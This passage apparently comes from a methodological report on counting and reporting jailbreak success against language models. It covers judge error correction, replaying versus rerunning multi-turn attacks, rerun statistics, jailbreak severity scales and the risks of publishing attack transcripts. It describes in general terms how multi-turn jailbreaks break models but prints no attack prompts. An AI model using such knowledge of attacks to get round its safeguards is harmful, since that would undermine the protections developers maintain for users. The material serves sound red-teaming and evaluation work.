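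Erez and colleagues report that success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the judge. They calculate this range from the share of replies on which Grok and the reference disagreed. It is a worst case because it assumes that all the disagreements change the rate in the same direction. If half the disagreements are false alarms and half are missed successes, the rate stays the same.

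Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors. If α is the true success rate, the average measured rate is

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In the example of two equally safe systems with measured success rates of 60% and 46%, the judge's TPR and FPR work out to 90% and 30% for the first system, and 76% and 16% for the second. Its overall accuracy is the same for both, so reporting only accuracy would hide the difference in its errors.

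False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose a judge recognises 95% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures. If the true rate is 1%, the measured rate is 5.9%, and about five out of six recorded successes are mistakes. A tester who knows both error rates can correct for them by rearranging the formula:

α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The judge's error rates have to come from replies by the same model to the same kind of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each target system and jailbreaking method. They mention an earlier study in which two judges often misread one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models. If a tester checks the judge on one model and applies the correction to another, the corrected rate may be less accurate than the original.

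Judging the apparent successes a second time removes many false alarms. In the study of Anthropic's models, an apparent success counted only if at least four of five judge models agreed, and the same five judged replies from every target. In the example above, a second judge with the same error rates as the first, making its mistakes independently, would lower the measured rate from 5.9% to about 1.2%, close to the true 1%. But language models often misread the same replies, so the improvement is smaller. Rechecking the successes also can't find harmful replies that the first judge missed, so testers should have someone review a random sample of the failures too.

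The record should include the judge's version and full instructions, the part of the conversation it received, the score that counts as a success and the rule for settling disagreements. Many judges are hosted models that may change or disappear. If the tester has saved every reply, a new judge can score the old and new runs together, so that a change of judge isn't mistaken for a change in the tested model.

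### How to rerun a finding

Before starting, anyone repeating a test should decide on the number of runs, the turn limit and the judge, and copy the original definition of success. Each run should begin in a fresh session, with memory and leftover files cleared as described earlier. The tester should then send the recorded messages in order and complete every planned run, even after a success. They should leave the original success out of the new count and report successes out of total runs, such as "2 out of 59", with any differences from the original configuration listed next to that figure.

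Someone with a saved conversation can test the whole attack by resending the user's messages and letting the model write a new reply at every turn. To test only the last step, they can give the model the saved transcript, including its old replies, and ask for just the next reply.

The two methods can give very different results. In the example, the history of C07 at turn 10 contains nine earlier replies, eight of them harmful. The model complied every time its previous reply was harmful, so replaying turn 10 with this history may succeed in ten runs out of ten. Resending all ten messages in fresh conversations would succeed in only about 5% of runs. A developer who saw ten successful replays might conclude that the attack always works, although it usually fails at the start.

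Replaying can also make a repaired model look broken. If an update prevents the model from breaking at turn 2, a replay from turn 10 misses that improvement because it supplies eight harmful replies that the new version would have refused to write. Replays, like branches, are still useful for measuring recovery, but the report has to specify which replies were copied from the old conversation and which were newly generated.

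Resending recorded messages works best when the tester wrote them all in advance. If the tester adapted each message to the last reply, the recorded message at turn 3 may refer to something that isn't in the new reply. A second tester can send it anyway and report a success rate for that fixed list of messages, but an adaptive tester might succeed more often. To reproduce an adaptive campaign, the second tester has to repeat the whole procedure.

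### What a failed rerun shows

If a jailbreak's true success rate is p and runs are independent, the chance that it fails in all ten of ten fresh conversations is (1 − p)¹⁰. The table gives this chance for several values of p, along with the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success.

| True success rate | Chance that ten runs all fail | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 9 |
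| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

Ten failures in ten tries are good evidence against a claim that a jailbreak works 30% of the time, but they are the most likely result for one that works 5% of the time. A developer who tries each reported jailbreak ten times, and closes the report as "not reproducible" if every try fails, would dismiss about 60% of the jailbreaks that work 5% of the time.

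A mistake in the original count makes this worse. Suppose the tester had reported the nine harmful replies in C07 as a 90% success rate. If fresh conversations succeeded at that rate, the chance of ten failures would be one in ten billion, and the developer would reasonably conclude that the report was wrong or that the model had changed. At the correct rate of 5%, ten failures would be unsurprising.

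Even 59 runs may be too few, because the 5% rate is only an estimate. The interval for one break in 20 conversations starts at about 0.13%, and at that rate a tester would need nearly 2,400 runs for a 95% chance of seeing another break.

We can check whether a failed rerun contradicts the original result by comparing the two sets of runs. Suppose the original test had one success in 20 conversations and the rerun had none in 59. If nothing changed between them, the one success was equally likely to occur in any of the 79 conversations, so it had a 25% chance of occurring in the first 20. The two results are therefore compatible. The rerun would need 380 conversations without a success to bring this chance down to 5%.

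If a rerun doesn't reproduce a failure, the original result still shows that the failure was possible, but the rerun provides evidence about how often it happens now. If the original tester made only one attempt and it produced the failure, the estimate of the current rate should come mostly from the rerun.

### Which templates have a place for the count

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields for reporting tests that find no harm, completed once for each model and category of harm. The template requires the trial unit, the exact number of independent trials and the number of harmful results counted in that unit. Other fields cover the number of replies per prompt, the correlation between those replies and the effective sample size. Anthropic's figure of four flagged prompts out of 328 would have been much easier to interpret if these fields had been filled in.

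The template is better for checking a count than for repeating a test. It has no fields for the date, the configuration, the judge or the transcript, though Kaur stresses elsewhere that the scoring rule affects the rate. Kaur says laboratories already hold all the data the template needs. This is plausible for the counts, but one field is for how often the procedure elicits harm from a model whose risk is acceptable, which Kaur admits is hard to estimate.

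Several other proposals rate how severe a jailbreak is. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, proposed a rating system in November 2026. The system is modelled on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws, and its main criteria are capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

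Anthropic's draft from earlier in the year has similar criteria. It scores a jailbreak on capability gain (how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools), how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack and how easily an attacker can find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. None of the four criteria is a success rate, but reliability counts indirectly, because a jailbreak scores lower for capability gain if an expert has to sort its good outputs from its bad ones. Reviewers may still raise the level if an unreliable technique produces a single very dangerous output.

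0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bounty programme for AI flaws, uses an explicit formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × fidelity)

The first three terms are the shares of vendors, models and subjects on which the jailbreak works, and the fourth, fidelity, is the average quality of the results. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average fidelity of 80%, scores 6.95 out of 10.

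The formula has no term for the number of tries, which could matter a lot if one success is enough to count a model as affected. Suppose a jailbreak has a 5% chance per conversation against each of ten models, two from each of five vendors. With one conversation per model, the vendor and model terms add about 0.3 points to the score on average. With 59 conversations per model, they add about 3.9, so the same jailbreak would score about 3.6 points higher because the tester ran more conversations.

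| Document | Main purpose | Trial unit | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaur's template | Weighing a test that found no harm | Required | Required |
| Frontier Model Forum proposal | Rating severity | Not among the criteria Ferreira lists | Not among the criteria Ferreira lists |
| Anthropic's draft scale | Rating severity | Not one of the four criteria | Not one of the four criteria |
| 0DIN's score | Rating a jailbreak's reach and quality | Not in the formula | Not in the formula |

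A severity scale doesn't have to include a success rate. A report that uses a scale without one should give the number of successes, the number of trials and the trial unit next to the severity score. If a jailbreak works in 5% of conversations, an attacker with an automated program needs about 20 conversations per success, which may cost very little. An attacker may never succeed if the developer blocks their account after a few suspicious requests. Readers need separate figures for severity and success rate to tell these cases apart.

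Public scoreboards can briefly state what their scores measure. Gray Swan labels its scores for chemical and biological misuse as the "chance of a break within one attempt", and its scores for cheating by AI agents as the share of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. Readers still need a definition of "attempt", because its meaning has changed between Gray Swan's competitions.

### What full logs cost, and who should see them

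The logs take up little storage. At 500 words per turn, the 200 turns in the example come to about 100,000 words, which is less than a megabyte of text. Gray Swan's tracker draws on 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. If each had five turns of that length, together they would take up about 130 gigabytes, which would fit on a laptop.

Judging every reply costs more, but testers can spend the money where it helps most. In the experiment by Erez and colleagues, a full scan of one model cost about $15, and using Grok to judge every category added $5.25. Replacing only the default judges where a change would help most raised accuracy from 72% to 88.6% for $1.66. Replacing all of them gave 89.3%, slightly below the best result.

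People who test by hand in a chat window may not have time to fill in every field for every turn, but they can save the chats and keep a spreadsheet with one line per conversation, including the failures. Even a line with only an identifier, a date, the number of turns and the turn of the first success is enough to calculate the success rate per conversation.

Publishing the logs is riskier than keeping them. A successful transcript may contain dangerous instructions, and the messages that produced it may work on other models. Under Anthropic's draft scale, a jailbreak that is already public gets the highest score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity rating.

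Publishing prompts also weakens later tests, because developers may train models on them, deliberately or by accident. A model can then learn to refuse those exact prompts without becoming safer in general. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason, and Kaur recommends that independent bodies maintain private test sets and control who can use them.

Restricted sharing depends on developers to receive reports and act on them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Even FAR.AI, which Gleave leads and which tests models for many developers before release, has had uneven experiences. Developers listen, but they dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. If only a developer who disputes the finding has the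 complete record, nobody else can settle the dispute.

Different readers also need different parts of the record. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguishes information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, and warns that mechanisms that confuse them may be too broad to act on or too narrow for proper oversight. A developer repairing a safeguard needs the exact messages and replies, while someone comparing success rates needs the counts, configuration, dates, judge and stopping rule, none of which contains dangerous instructions.

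Testers can therefore publish most of the record and restrict the rest. In the example, they could release everything in both tables except the messages and replies, which would go to the developer and an independent reviewer. They could also publish a checksum of each transcript, a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone alters a single character. Readers couldn't reconstruct the transcript from the code, but the reviewer could use it to confirm that the file hadn't changed since publication.

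A checksum can't show that the log is complete or that the verdicts are right. To check completeness, the reviewer can compare the log with the developer's usage records, which should show 20 conversations on the test account that day. To check the verdicts, the reviewer can score a random sample of successes and failures without seeing the original judge's decisions, and publish how often their verdicts matched the judge's.
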